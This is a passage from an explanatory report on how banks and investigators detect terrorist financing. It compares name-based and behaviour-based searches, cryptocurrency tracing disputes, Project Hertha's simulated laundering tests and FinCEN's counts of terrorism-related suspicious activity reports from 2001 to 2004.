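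Hubs, wallets that handle many unrelated transfers, make it difficult to trace a suspect's associates. In June 2023 Israel announced that it had seized about $1.7 million in cryptocurrency linked to Hezbollah and Iran's Quds Force. The seizure targeted Tawfiq Muhammad Said Al-Law, a Syria-based operator of a hawala, an informal money-transfer business. *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* (2024), by Chainalysis, reports 904 transfers by his known wallet in just under a year, 145 of them involving mainstream exchanges. Some wallets he dealt with had each received between millions of dollars and more than $1 billion, in hundreds to tens of thousands of transfers unrelated to him. Chainalysis suspected that some of these wallets belonged to service providers, such as brokers and other hawalas.

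A cryptocurrency service pools its customers' deposits, so when money later leaves one of its addresses, only the service's private records show which customer it belongs to. According to Blockworks' *Chainalysis calls for nuance when assessing crypto’s role in terror financing*, Chainalysis therefore considers it often unproductive to keep tracing funds once they reach a service. An investigator then has to ask the service for its records, as with a bank.

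### The dispute over Hamas's cryptocurrency

On October 10, 2023, three days after Hamas attacked Israel, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that wallets linked to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, had received as much as $93 million in cryptocurrency between August 2021 and June 2023. It cited data from Elliptic, a blockchain-analysis company. It also reported that Hamas-linked wallets had received $41 million over a similar period, citing another company, BitOK. A week later, 105 members of Congress asked the White House and the Treasury for a plan to stop such groups from using cryptocurrency (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023, *U.S. lawmakers are taking aim at digital assets' role*).

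Chainalysis responded that some estimates were counting all the money that passed through a service as terrorist money. It gave the example of an address that had received about $82 million, of which a wallet with known terrorist ties had sent about $450,000, or roughly 0.5 percent. Counting the whole amount as terrorist money would multiply the traced sum by about 180. The address had handled more than 1,300 deposits and 1,200 withdrawals in seven and a half months, according to CryptoSlate's *Chainalysis says crypto usage for terror financing is ‘tiny fraction’*. That looks much more like a business than a fundraiser's private wallet.

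The $450,000 may leave out some terrorist money, because it includes only money from a wallet that investigators already knew about. Some of the service's other customers could have been terrorists whom nobody had identified. The true figure could lie anywhere between the two amounts. The pattern of transactions makes a figure near the lower one more likely, but it cannot show the exact amount.

Elliptic then said that the press had misinterpreted its data, and that the amounts Hamas had raised in cryptocurrency "remain tiny compared to other funding sources". Ian Talley, one of the *Journal*'s reporters, pointed to Elliptic's July post, which had described Israeli seizures of wallets worth $94 million "linked to" Palestinian Islamic Jihad, according to CoinDesk's *Media Reported Hamas Got Millions Via Crypto* (2023). Talley had a point, because "linked to" is easy to misread. It can mean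 that the group controls the wallet, or that the wallet belongs to a business the group has used.

The *Journal* later corrected a separate claim in the article, that Palestinian Islamic Jihad had sent more than $12 million in cryptocurrency to Hezbollah. The correction, reproduced in Blockchain Tipsheet's *Correction Issued On Crypto And Terrorist Financing Article*, says that the two groups "may have exchanged up to $12 million". The new wording does not specify who paid whom and gives the amount as a maximum.

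Chainalysis was right that a service's turnover is a poor measure of terrorist financing, but that does not establish how much the groups received. The company said that precise estimates are very difficult without seizures or other information that law enforcement has confirmed.

### People with no recorded link

If the seed in the six-account example had never used the remittance shop, the walker could never reach Carla and Dan, and both would score exactly zero. That would not be evidence of innocence, since Dan could be planning an attack of his own.

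Even with access to every transaction, an analyst may not know which addresses are involved in illicit activity. In early 2023 Chainalysis estimated that illicit cryptocurrency transactions in 2022 had totalled $20.6 billion, and a year later it raised the estimate to $39.6 billion. Creditors' claims against FTX, a collapsed exchange, accounted for $8.7 billion of the increase. Much of the rest came from the company's decision to count services in sanctioned jurisdictions and from active addresses that it had not previously identified as illicit, although their transactions were already on public ledgers.

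A known suspect can also start again with a new address. The United States sanctioned Farrukh Fayzimatov, a fundraiser for the Syrian armed group Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, in 2021 and listed one of his bitcoin addresses. *The 2024 Crypto Crime Report* found that he had since created more addresses and collected more than $12,000. Fayzimatov asks for donations on social media, so investigators can use a new address as a seed as soon as he advertises it. A fundraiser who shared addresses privately would be harder to follow.

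The September 11 hijackers' records show how links from known suspects can fail to reach others in the same plot. The links that Jonas and Harper describe lead from al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar to the other three hijackers of Flight 77, and to Ahmed al-Nami and Saeed al-Ghamdi, who hijacked another plane and had used one of al-Hazmi's addresses. Mohamed Atta and four other hijackers had connections among themselves, including a shared phone number and credit card, but none of the listed links joins them to al-Hazmi's group. Jonas and Harper say that more connections existed, so the FBI might have found one between the two groups. Without one, a search that started from al-Hazmi and al-Mihdhar would have given Atta a score of zero.

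## How does a search without a name work, and what have trials of it found?

If no record linked Mohamed Atta to the suspects the government knew about, a bank could have found him only by noticing something odd about his account. According to the 9/11 Commission's staff, banks look for odd behaviour at two points. Tellers learn a list of warning signs and watch for them when they deal with customers in person. Later, a specialist office runs software over the bank's transactions, and analysts decide which alerts to report. There are several ways to tell the software what counts as odd.

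### Rules and comparisons

The simplest way to search without a name is to apply a fixed rule to every customer. People with money to hide often split it into deposits below the $10,000 reporting threshold for cash, so a bank might set an alert for any customer whose cash deposits add up to more than $10,000 in five days. Someone who deposits $4,000 on Monday, $3,500 on Wednesday and $3,000 on Friday would trigger it, but so would a café depositing its takings. The bank can exempt cafés, but launderers could then open one to avoid the alert.

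Software can also compare customers with their own past. It takes this month's figure, subtracts the customer's average, and divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the figure normally varies:

z = (this month − average month) ÷ standard deviation

If a customer sends an average of $200 a month abroad, with a standard deviation of $50, sending $500 gives a score of 6. A fixed rule set at $1,000 would miss the change. But people's finances also change when they marry, lose a job or inherit money, and a new customer has no past transactions to compare with.

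The bank can compare a new customer with similar customers instead. Suppose a foreign student opens an account and receives $8,000 from abroad in the first month. If the bank's other foreign students receive an average of $6,000 in their first month, with a standard deviation of $2,000, the score is 1. If the bank compares the student with all its customers under 25, who receive an average of $500 with a standard deviation of $1,000, the score is 7.5.

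The choice of comparison group would have mattered for the September 11 hijackers. They called themselves students and banked like students, so software that grouped customers by occupation would have compared them with people whose banking looked much like theirs.

### Scores for being unusual

Anomaly-detection software tries to catch customers who are unusual in ways that nobody thought to write a rule about. It scores how much each customer differs from the others across many measures at once.

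One widely used method, the isolation forest, separates customers with random cuts. Suppose six customers made 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 50 transfers last month. The software picks a random point between 1 and 50 and divides the customers into those below it and those above it. It has a 45 in 49 chance of picking a point between 5 and 50, which leaves the busiest customer alone after a single cut. The software keeps cutting until everyone is alone, then starts again with new random cuts, and repeats this many times. On average, it takes 1.1 cuts to isolate the busiest customer and 4.0 to isolate the one with three transfers. It converts these averages into scores between 0 and 1:

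score = 2^(−average number of cuts ÷ c)

Here c is the typical number of cuts for a group of that size, 2.9 for six customers. The busiest customer scores 0.77, and the customer with three transfers scores 0.39. A real system would also make cuts on amounts, times, destinations and anything else the bank records.

The score doesn't show why the busiest customer made 50 transfers. She may be paying a firm's wages. Jonas and Harper argued that searching for anomalies could be worse than searching at random, because terrorists could defeat it by acting as normally as possible. It would be worse than random only if terrorists looked more ordinary than the average customer. That would be difficult for someone buying flying lessons with money from abroad, but easier for someone living on a salary and savings.

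### Shapes in a network

Some schemes look ordinary when each payment or account is examined separately. Suppose eleven people each send $900 to the same account, and the next day its owner sends the whole $9,900 abroad. Analysts call many payments into one account a fan-in, and many payments out of one account a fan-out. Software can search everybody's payments for these patterns, or for a cycle in which money passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. Unlike chaining, this search does not begin with a suspect's payments.

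Innocent people's payments form the same shapes. The eleven payers might be parents paying for a school trip. The bank can narrow the search by adding conditions, such as how quickly the money leaves or whether the payers have sent money to that account before. It will still see only part of a scheme that runs through several banks, because it only has records of payments that involve its own customers.

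### Names in the training data

A model trained on past cases can combine these signs and learn how much weight to give each. But those cases may have begun with names. *Project Hertha*, a test of financial-crime software by the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, lists several sources from which a payment system could get labelled cases, including banks' earlier suspicious activity reports and intelligence from law enforcement.

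Suppose a bank trains a model on 100 past reports, 80 of which it filed because the police had asked about the customer. If the police were mostly investigating people who sent money to one region, the model will treat transfers to that region as a warning sign. It may then flag a customer whom nobody has named, which is still seedless detection, but the pattern it learned partly reflects whom the police were investigating. A terrorist with no connection to the region may get a low score.

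The names can also make the model's test results misleading. After a police request, a bank may restrict the customer's account, and the model may learn to treat the resulting drop in activity as a sign of crime. Suppose the bank tests the model on 50 more reports, 40 of them prompted by the police, and it finds all 40 but only one of the other ten. Its success rate is 82 percent overall but 10 percent for the unprompted reports. The bank can reduce this problem by using only transactions from before each request and by counting the unprompted reports separately.

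### Profiles drawn from the September 11 hijackers

Investigators had so few past cases of terrorism to train a model on that they first tried to write profiles themselves. The FBI's list of the September 11 hijackers' distinguishing features included heavy spending on airfares, particularly in first class. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought the list might help detect another plot exactly like that one, but expected the next plot to look entirely different.

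One hijacker did attract a bank's attention. A branch refused to cash a cheque for Marwan al-Shehhi because his identity documents showed different addresses, and the bank issued an internal alert to watch his account for possible fraud. The staff considered this a minor incident and saw no reason to suspect serious crime, let alone terrorism. That seems right, since many people move house without updating every document. A bank may therefore have no way of knowing that a customer flagged by its monitoring is a terrorist.

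The New York Clearinghouse, a consortium of the largest banks, spent two years trying to develop a financial profile of terrorist operatives with the help of government investigators, and concluded that it could not be done. The staff don't describe what the group tried, so it is hard to know whether the group had too few cases or found that too many innocent customers fitted every pattern. Software has improved greatly since then, but it still needs examples of terrorists' accounts to learn from.

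FinCEN had no more success with fund-raising. In January 2002 it published five possible cases based on reports that banks had filed. The cases showed familiar signs of money laundering, such as splitting deposits to stay below $10,000, or gathering money through several channels and sending it to a few people abroad. Their main connection to terrorism was that the customers were, in FinCEN's phrase, "nationals of countries associated with terrorist activity".

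FinCEN warned banks not to treat nationality or ethnicity alone as a sign of crime. The Commission's staff feared that without better indicators some would do so anyway, which would be unfair to customers and produce a great many useless reports. They still saw some value in monitoring for terrorist financing, because it prevents open fund-raising and forces terrorists to use riskier and more expensive methods. They thought this deterrent effect was significant but impossible to measure.

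### Seisint's list of 1,200 people

In the days after the September 11 attacks, Hank Asher, the owner of the data company Seisint, used software he had developed for marketing to search for possible terrorists in the United States. Jonas and Harper retell the story from a book by the journalist Robert O'Harrow. Asher chose characteristics that he thought might suggest a link to terrorism, with ethnicity and religion among the most important. The first search returned 32,000 people, and another algorithm cut the list to 419. He eventually produced a list of the 1,200 people he considered the biggest threats, and five of them were hijackers in the attacks.

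This is much better than chance, since 1,200 names picked at random from nearly 300 million people would almost certainly have included none of the 19 hijackers. But Jonas and Harper point out that more than 99 percent of the list was wrong, even though Asher made it when the hijackers' identities and methods were already known. They count the other 1,195 people as false positives, which is probably close to the truth, although the story doesn't show that all of them were innocent.

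The bigger problem is that Asher knew about the attack and could choose characteristics he knew the hijackers had. Finding some of the hijackers this way therefore shows little about whether the software would have picked them out in August 2001. A fair trial would have used criteria chosen without knowledge of the hijackers, or tested Asher's criteria on a different plot.

### A British bank's algorithm

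Levitt and Dubner's *SuperFreakonomics*, a 2009 popular economics book, describes an attempt to use an algorithm to find terrorists among a British bank's customers. According to their website, Freakonomics, a banker called "Ian Horsley" worked on the algorithm with Levitt, an economist.

One of the signs was a lack of life insurance. According to the book, a 26-year-old family man who thinks he may blow himself up is unlikely to spend money on a policy. Econlib (2009), an economics website, objected that insurers usually refuse to pay for suicide only in the first year or two of a policy, so a terrorist with a family and some patience would have an extra reason to buy one.

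The objection undermines the explanation, but terrorists might still, for some other reason, be less likely to have life insurance. Without a good explanation, though, it is harder to know whether a pattern among a few known terrorists is a coincidence. Publishing the sign also helps future terrorists avoid it.

Levitt published an academic version of the work in 2012, using detailed records from a large British bank. Many personal characteristics and banking habits correlated strongly with involvement in terrorism, and having both an Islamic first name and surname was among the strongest predictors. The method depended above all on one pattern of banking behaviour, which Levitt identified only as "Variable Z". Keeping the pattern secret makes detection harder for terrorists to evade, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the method works.

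The bank could not have calculated these correlations unless somebody had already connected some of its customers with terrorism. In a talk reported by ABA Journal's *The Obvious Is Never Simple When Steven Levitt Talks About It*, Levitt said the best single predictor was using a cash machine within five minutes of another terrorist. This predictor depends even more directly on known terrorists, because the bank has to know who the other terrorist is, so the search is seeded.

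Levitt also said that the September 11 hijackers' card bills did not look like an ordinary American's, because they showed no rent or mortgage payments but a lot of spending on flying lessons. But the Commission's staff found the hijackers' banking entirely normal for foreign students. Both can be right, because they compared the hijackers with different groups. Flying lessons would stand out among foreign students too, but much less among those at a flight school.

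There seems to be no public record of how many of the people the algorithm flagged later proved to be terrorists. Strong correlations in past data are a reason to test a method, and the secrecy may conceal some successes, but the public evidence includes no confirmed hits.

### The warning signs banks use now

In April 2025 FinCEN gave banks a list of 11 warning signs for money connected with the Islamic State. None requires a suspect's name, but six require knowledge of where the group operates, which countries its supporters send money through, or how they express their support.

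| Warning sign, in short | Could a bank apply it without knowing anything about the Islamic State? |
|---|---|
| Trying to buy travel tickets after abruptly selling assets, closing accounts or receiving a lot of unexplained cash | Yes |
| Abruptly seeking as many loans and credit cards as possible | Yes |
| Suddenly making more use of payment methods that hide where money comes from or goes | Yes |
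| Receiving a sudden run of unexplained cash deposits | Yes, although deposits from areas where the group is prevalent count separately |
| Logging in from several countries at almost the same time | Yes, although the countries can add to the suspicion |
| Collecting small payments and sending the total to one person | No, the recipient must be in a region where the group is prevalent |
| Using one card or account to book travel for several unrelated people | No, the destination must be an area of known activity |
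| Sending money to several apparently unrelated people abroad | No, they must be in countries known for helping the group's money to move |
| Depositing money locally that someone withdraws elsewhere | No, the withdrawals must be where the group is prevalent |
| Putting cryptocurrency into a wallet in one place that someone cashes out in another | No, the second place must be where the group is prevalent |
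| Raising funds through social media profiles that support the group | No, the bank must recognise its symbols or language |

The five signs that describe only behaviour also fit many people who are not terrorists. Someone who sells a car, closes an account and buys a plane ticket may be emigrating. Borrowing as much as possible and not repaying is a common fraud, and the seven credit-card customers in FinCEN's early example of a proactive report had allegedly done something similar. Using the geographical signs narrows the search but would miss an attacker who never sends money to such a place or travels there.

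FinCEN says that no single sign is enough and tells banks to consider the customer's history and whether several signs occur together. It compiled its advice from bank reports, public sources and information from law enforcement. Some of the cases behind these sources may well have begun with a name, so the list of signs has the same problem as a model trained on earlier reports.

People who act alone are especially hard to recognise. Drawing on the US Treasury's 2024 risk assessment, FinCEN says that homegrown attackers tend to pay for their activities legally, from savings or by selling possessions, and that few financial indicators are unique to them. Some closed accounts suddenly before an attack, or sold valuables hurriedly with no apparent concern for price. Others made more use of cash withdrawals, prepaid cards or payments between individuals. A bank could notice such a change by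 comparing each customer's activity with that customer's past activity, but only if the change came early enough and the account had been open long enough to show a normal pattern.

The amounts can also be small when an organisation pays. The Islamic State's Central Asian branch reportedly sent at least $2,000 in cryptocurrency to the men who attacked the Crocus concert hall in Moscow in 2024. A rule that flagged every transfer of that size would flag many ordinary payments.

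### Pooling data from British banks

Recent trials of behaviour-based searches have mostly concerned financial crime other than terrorist financing. In 2024 the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime in Britain, began a project with seven banks that supplied account data. Adrian Searle, who ran the agency's economic crime centre, told AML Intelligence that the data covered only accounts with "multiple clear indicators of economic crime". A joint team of about 15 to 20 officers, analysts and data scientists examined this data alongside the agency's own records.

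This search combined seeded and seedless detection. A bank could select an account because of its activity, but the team could then connect the owner with someone the agency already knew about. The combined data also included suspicious activity reports, fraud complaints and transactions by customers the banks considered higher risk, and a police inquiry could have contributed to any of these.

*Seven banks share data with UK law enforcement in 'dirty money' crackdown* (Ridley and Cruise, 2024) reports that by July 2024 the pilot had identified eight new crime networks that might be exploiting the financial system. The National Crime Agency's *National Economic Crime Centre Annual Report 2024-2025* credits the pilot with 338 tactical intelligence reports and six new investigations. Two of the banks also changed their transaction-monitoring rules.

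That ratio understates the project's value, because many of the reports helped with existing investigations. The agency's main example concerns a gang from the Western Balkans that was already suspected of laundering cash when the team began to look for its money. According to the National Crime Agency's *10 Year Anniversary of the UK's Public Private Partnerships* (2025), the team's work helped to identify suspects and gave investigators enough evidence to propose a separate charge of mortgage fraud. The police arrested four people.

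The project became permanent in July 2025. By the time of the National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, it included eight banks and had sent law enforcement more than 100 pieces of financial intelligence. The agency had begun more than 50 pieces of intelligence work as a result. Neither annual report gives the share of flagged accounts that proved to be criminal or compares the results with what investigators would have found without the pooled data. The results the agency describes concern organised crime, although terrorist financing is one of the nine priorities British authorities have set for the financial sector.

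### A simulated country with 2,000 laundering schemes

Project Hertha, by contrast, measured exactly how many criminal accounts each method found, but its customers and criminals were both artificial.

The researchers needed to know which accounts in their data were criminal, and no suitable real data existed, so they trained AI models on anonymised bank records and used them to simulate a year of UK payments. The simulation had 1.8 million accounts at eight imaginary banks and 308 million transactions. The researchers then added 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and experts' advice. About 1 percent of accounts were criminal, or roughly nine per scheme.

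The researchers trained the models on nine months of data with labelled examples of seven types of scheme. They tested the models on the remaining three months and also checked whether the models could find three other types, for which the training data had no labelled examples. Each model flagged the 1 percent of accounts it ranked most suspicious. Choosing the same number of accounts at random would have found about 1 percent of the criminal ones.

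Each bank had full data on its own customers but little on the wider network. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer and a coded identifier for each party. The researchers tested each data source alone, then let the banks use the payment system's risk scores in their own models. They also tested anomaly detection, which used no labelled examples.

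| Share of criminal accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Banks using the payment system's scores | Anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types with labelled examples | 52% | 48% | 57% | 8% |
| New types | 33% | 31% | 41% | 5% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% | 6% |

The BIS Innovation Hub reports that combining the two sources let banks find 49 percent of criminal accounts instead of 44 percent, a 12 percent improvement. The gain was larger for new types of scheme. Zheng and colleagues also found that sharing information across institutions helped when they tested chaining with models that had no known suspect to start from.

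Anomaly detection did about six times better than chance but found less than a sixth as many criminal accounts as the payment system's trained model. More than nine in ten of the accounts the anomaly detector flagged were innocent. The researchers concluded that without labelled examples, the software treats any rare pattern as an anomaly. The comparison may be a little unfair to the anomaly detector, which seems to have had only the payment system's limited data. A bank with fuller records might do better.

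The trained models' success with new types is impressive, though those schemes were not entirely new. One of them involved a recently opened account, an abrupt change in behaviour, transfers to risky countries and money that moved on quickly, and all of these features were present in the types used for training. Detecting a new combination of familiar signs is easier than detecting a crime that looks like nothing in the training data.

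On the payment system's data, a newer deep-learning model raised average precision for new types from 0.10 to 0.23. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more criminals with fewer false alarms. People in the industry told the researchers that anything above 0.30 is high for this kind of task.

The bank can also flag fewer accounts. When the payment system flagged only the 500 most suspicious accounts, 5 percent of them were innocent. When it flagged enough to find 51 percent of the criminal accounts, 73 percent of those flagged were innocent. A bank with few investigators might prefer the shorter list, but it would miss most of the criminal accounts.

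### Whether the results would hold for terrorists

Hertha's money-laundering models learned from many labelled schemes, but software looking for terrorists would have far fewer examples. Jonas and Harper counted only one or two major terrorist incidents every few years, each planned differently. Terrorists are also far rarer than one account in 100, which makes false alarms a much bigger problem.

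The network methods would find little when an attacker pays for everything from one account. Hertha's payment-system data were considerably less effective against schemes with fewer accounts and a mix of cash and other payments. The September 11 hijackers had several accounts and some shared addresses, but they also brought in large amounts of cash and traveller's cheques, and used cards to draw on accounts overseas.

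Fund-raising has more in common with the schemes in the test. FinCEN describes Mohammed Azharuddin Chhipa, a Virginia man who collected donations online and in person between 2019 and 2022, converted them to cryptocurrency and sent more than $185,000 to Türkiye. Smugglers then took the money to Islamic State members in Syria. Software that searches for many small payments into one account, followed by larger transfers out, might flag the electronic part of such an operation, but it would also flag a genuine relief appeal. FinCEN doesn't say whether a bank's alert helped catch Chhipa.

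Anomaly detection probably performs poorly on terrorist financing too. Hertha's launderers made large cash deposits, moved money rapidly and abruptly changed their behaviour, and the software still missed 94 percent of their accounts. A homegrown attacker who spends his own savings leaves even less unusual activity to detect.

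## How many terrorism reports and cases began with a known name?

For nearly three years after the September 11 attacks, FinCEN read the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that mentioned terrorism and counted how many followed outside information, such as a list, a police inquiry or a news story. At first nearly all of them did, but by 2004 only one in five of the reports from banks did.

### FinCEN's counts from 2001 to 2004

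The first count appeared in August 2002 in FinCEN's *SAR Activity Review*, a periodical for the institutions that file the reports. It covered the period from the day after the September 11 attacks to the end of March 2002. FinCEN searched its database for words such as "terrorist", "hijacker" and "World Trade Center" and found 1,606 reports. Of these, 1,369 followed an apparent match with a name that the government had given to banks. FinCEN put this share at 85 percent. Including another 96 reports that followed other government requests raises the share to 91 percent.

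Three later issues continued the series without a gap until June 2004.

| Period | Reports counted | Followed outside information | Did not | No reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 12, 2001, to March 2002 | 1,606 | 1,465 (91%) | 94 (6%) | 47 (3%) |
| April to September 2002 | 717 | 531 (74%) | 153 (21%) | 33 (5%) |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | 290 | 84 (29%) | 206 (71%) | 0 |
| April 2003 to June 2004, banks and similar institutions only | 1,014 | about 203 (20%) | about 811 (80%) | 0 |

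From April 2002, FinCEN counted a report as prompted if the bank had found the customer's name in the news. In the first sample, it had put such reports among the 94 filed for "other reasons". Another 40 of those 94 concerned pilots or students at flight schools, whom banks presumably reported because some of the hijackers had trained as pilots.

FinCEN's summaries are less exact than its counts. It later wrote that 75 to 80 percent of reports had been reactive just after the attacks, which is too low for the first sample and fits the second better. In November 2003 the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group published FinCEN's statement that a third of terrorism reports came from government lists or section 314(a) requests. This seems to loosely describe the third sample. The detailed count in the same issue is 29 percent, even though it also includes subpoenas and names from the news.

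### Why the share fell

FinCEN took the change as a sign that banks were relying less on lists and recognising possible terrorism on their own. That was partly true, since unprompted reports rose from 153 to 206 between the second and third samples, which each cover six months. But prompted reports fell from 531 to 84. If they had stayed at 531, unprompted reports would have made up only 28 percent of the total.

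The most likely reason for the fall is that lists produce matches in bursts. When the government sends out a long list, every bank searches its records and reports any matches. Few new matches follow until the government adds more names. Monthly figures from the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group fit this explanation. Banks filed 446 reports that mentioned terrorism in October 2001, 112 in February 2002, 312 in May and only 24 in September.

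Unprompted reports increased again in 2003–04, to more than 300 every six months, but much of the increase may have come from two institutions. They filed 38 percent of the last sample, or about 385 reports, and the Bank Secrecy Act Advisory Group described the reports from both as comprehensive and proactive. The other 175 institutions filed about 629 reports. If none of the 385 followed outside information, all 203 reports that did came from these other institutions and made up 32 percent of their filings, slightly more than the share in the previous sample.

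The earlier sample was lopsided too, since three banks filed 155 of its 290 reports. FinCEN doesn't say whether those three were working from lists. If none of their reports followed outside information, 62 percent of the other filers' reports did. The counts are therefore weak evidence of what a typical bank was doing.

The four samples contain 3,627 reports in total, of which about 2,283, or 63 percent, followed outside information. This majority depends on which institutions are counted. In 2003–04 other businesses, mostly money transmitters and cheque cashers, filed another 1,161 reports about terrorism. FinCEN didn't divide these into reactive and proactive, but government lists or press reports appear only about 24 times in its breakdown of their contents. Adding all 1,161 to the total would lower the share that followed outside information to about 48 percent.

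It isn't clear that they belong there. More than half of the reports from money transmitters and similar businesses described structuring, or splitting transactions to avoid a reporting rule. Many included no description of the transaction, so FinCEN could not have known what had prompted them.

### What the proactive reports described

An unprompted report isn't necessarily about terrorism. FinCEN's example, the seven credit-card customers, describes a common fraud. The breakdown of the banks' 1,014 reports suggests that many others were equally vague. Wires to foreign countries appeared in 255 reports, foreign nationals in 176 and charities in 92. Some reports fell into several categories.

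A few of the reports described stranger behavior. One institution reported a customer who seemed to be buying maps and books about bridge construction, and another reported someone who took pictures of the building's interior. Both institutions had also called the police. This behavior is at least a reason to think of terrorism, but it has nothing to do with how the customers used their accounts.

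Banks also had an incentive to report charities whether or not they had noticed anything wrong. Gordon (2012), in *Terrorism Financing Indicators for Financial Institutions in the United States*, describes informal interviews in which bank compliance officers indicated that some institutions took a defensive approach to charities that sent money to terrorism "hot spots". A bank might refuse such a charity as a customer, or file a report after any large transaction. The evidence is anecdotal, but it fits FinCEN's complaint about defensive filing.

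Other reports may have looked proactive even though they began with a name. After a police inquiry, banks often kept watching the customer's account and filed further reports, some of which named new suspects who shared an address or had exchanged payments with the customer. Banks would not have done this chaining without the police inquiry. FinCEN doesn't explain how it classified these follow-up reports.

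Some reports from securities firms were also hard to classify. These firms filed 31 of the reports in 2003–04, and about a third of those followed sanctions matches or police requests. FinCEN attributed another quarter to the firms' continuing checks on existing accounts but added that the customers' names had appeared in news articles, so that quarter could be counted as beginning either with or without a known name.

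By early 2003 several banks had internal watchlists that alerted tellers when a customer had behaved suspiciously before. If a teller reports someone on such a list, the report is better counted as seedless detection, even though it starts from a name. The bank found the suspect itself through his earlier behaviour, and the authorities may never have heard of him.

FinCEN published no outcomes for any of the four samples. Its closest measure was how often banks had also contacted the authorities directly, which they did in about 32 percent of cases in the first sample, 16 percent in the second and 23 percent in the third. These figures indicate how urgent the matter seemed to the bank, and FinCEN didn't break them down by what had prompted the report. In the first sample, 1,016 reports listed the amount involved as zero. Since nearly all the reports in that sample followed a government list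 or request, many of these probably gave investigators little more than a customer's name that resembled one on a list.

### Reports that FinCEN's searches would miss

FinCEN's search was also more likely to find reports that began with a known name. A bank that found a customer on a watchlist would naturally say so, and "watch list" was one of the phrases FinCEN searched for. If a bank instead noticed odd deposits by a customer nobody had named, it would probably describe them as possible money laundering, and FinCEN's search would miss the report even if the customer was sending money to terrorists.

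Reports from before the attacks suggest that the terrorism label depended heavily on names. Between April 1996 and the end of August 2001, institutions filed about 640,000 SARs. FinCEN found only 32 from before the attacks that mentioned terrorism, and 21 of these described activity related to it. The reasons FinCEN lists for the 21 all involve a particular person or group. Some were on the Treasury's list of terrorists, and others were individuals believed to have links with terrorist organisations. None of the reports pointed to an impending attack.

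After September 11, FinCEN searched its existing case files, built from SARs and other bank records, for signs of terrorist funding. In one case, seven banks had filed 649 reports over three and a half years about deposits totalling $9 million. Thirty-seven people had used 44 accounts to make the deposits on behalf of four businesses, one of them described as a relief organisation. They split most of the deposits to avoid the reporting threshold, and the money was wired to a company in the Middle East within a day or two.

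The banks had noticed this behaviour hundreds of times without being given a name, but they couldn't tell from it what the money was for. FinCEN presented the case as an illustration of what terrorist fund-raising could look like and did not claim that it was terrorist fund-raising. If the money did go to terrorists, this case alone would contain more unprompted reports than the first three samples combined, and a keyword search could have missed most of them.

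The 2003–04 count may have been biased in the opposite direction. By then, institutions could mark an activity as suspected terrorist financing on the reporting forms, and FinCEN counted marked reports as well as those containing the right words. A filer with a vague worry about a foreign customer could now add to the total by marking a form. Part of the apparent growth in proactive reports could therefore reflect greater use of the label.

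### Where the sanctions matches went

Only 20 percent of reports in the last sample began with a name, even though a rule change should have increased the number that did. In November 2003, in the middle of the period that sample covers, FinCEN told institutions to file an SAR whenever they confirmed a match with the Treasury's sanctions list and the amount was large enough. Changes in the rules on sanctions matches therefore don't explain why fewer reports began with a name.

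The rule that removed such reports came on December 23, 2004, six months after the series ended. Banks had complained about reporting the same match twice, once to the Treasury's sanctions office and once to FinCEN. FinCEN (2004) therefore announced that banks would only need to tell the sanctions office when they blocked a transaction involving someone listed as a terrorist or major drug trafficker. A bank would still have to file an SAR if it had further information or if the activity was suspicious apart from the match. The sanctions office would pass its reports to FinCEN, which would add them to the database.

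According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Financial Institutions Used FinCEN Guidance Designed To Avoid Duplicate Filing of Reports* (2017), the sanctions office received 3,653 reports of blocked transactions under its terrorism and drug programmes between 2010 and 2012. FinCEN failed to load about 3,220 of them, or 88 percent, into its database. At first the software did not finish saving the data, and later a new database rejected the reports because some required fields were blank. FinCEN discovered the gap only in April 2013, two months after the audit began.

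The auditors found only 95 SARs that banks had filed themselves on these matches, of which 75 added information or described activity that was suspicious for some other reason. The audit doesn't separate terrorism from drugs, so it can't show how many of the 3,653 matches involved suspected terrorists.

It does show that a later version of FinCEN's count could greatly understate the share of terrorism reports that began with a known name. Suppose banks made 1,000 reports that began with a sanctions match and another 1,000 that nobody had prompted. If 88 percent of the sanctions-match reports were missing from the database, an analyst would find 120 of them and all 1,000 of the unprompted ones. Sanctions matches would then seem to account for 11 percent of reports instead of half.

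The authorities have since recovered the missing information, but FinCEN posted it as spreadsheets on a separate portal, so anyone who counts only SARs will still miss most of the sanctions matches. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* doesn't divide terrorism reports by what prompted them. It mentions just over 80 terrorism-related SARs in which banks cited information they had shared with one another. That information could have been a name that one bank passed to another, or two banks' observations of the same odd transfers.

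### Cases that a bank's report started

Report counts can't show which method finds terrorists, so we turn to individual cases. The clearest public example of a terrorism investigation that began with a bank's own suspicion is the previously mentioned FBI inquiry into unorthodox overseas transfers. According to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Initiates Material Support of Terrorism Investigation*, the parties included an American company and a money-transfer business in the Middle East, which immediately sent the money on. The FBI knew or suspected that some of the final recipients were involved in terrorism.

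Would it have been a terrorism case if the FBI had known none of the recipients? Two other cases from the same issue of the periodical give some idea. Both also started with an SAR and involved a Middle Eastern country:

- A bank reported that someone was depositing a series of cheques, each for just under $10,000, into a personal account. The money was supposedly for needy people in the Middle East. After several years of investigation, prosecutors charged seven people with crimes including money laundering and tax fraud.
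- A shopkeeper sent more than $10 million to a Middle Eastern country through an unlicensed hawala. The shopkeeper pleaded guilty to failing to register the business and to filing a false tax return.

Neither summary mentions terrorist recipients or a terrorism charge, although the purported charity looks at least as much like terrorist fund-raising as the transfers in the FBI's case do. The most obvious difference is that the FBI's case had known recipients. Without them, it might have ended as an ordinary prosecution for laundering or for moving money without a licence.

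The summary describes the inquiry as a terrorism investigation from the start but doesn't say when the FBI recognised the recipients. Agents may have checked the names as soon as the report came in, or in the years after September 11 they may have thought large unexplained transfers to the Middle East were reason enough to open one. Three summaries are too few to support a general rule, especially as the agencies chose them to show banks that their reports were useful.

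Even so, the FBI's case shows how a bank could unknowingly lead the authorities to a terrorist by reporting odd behaviour, if the authorities already know of someone at the other end of the payments.

### How often bank reports appear in terrorism investigations

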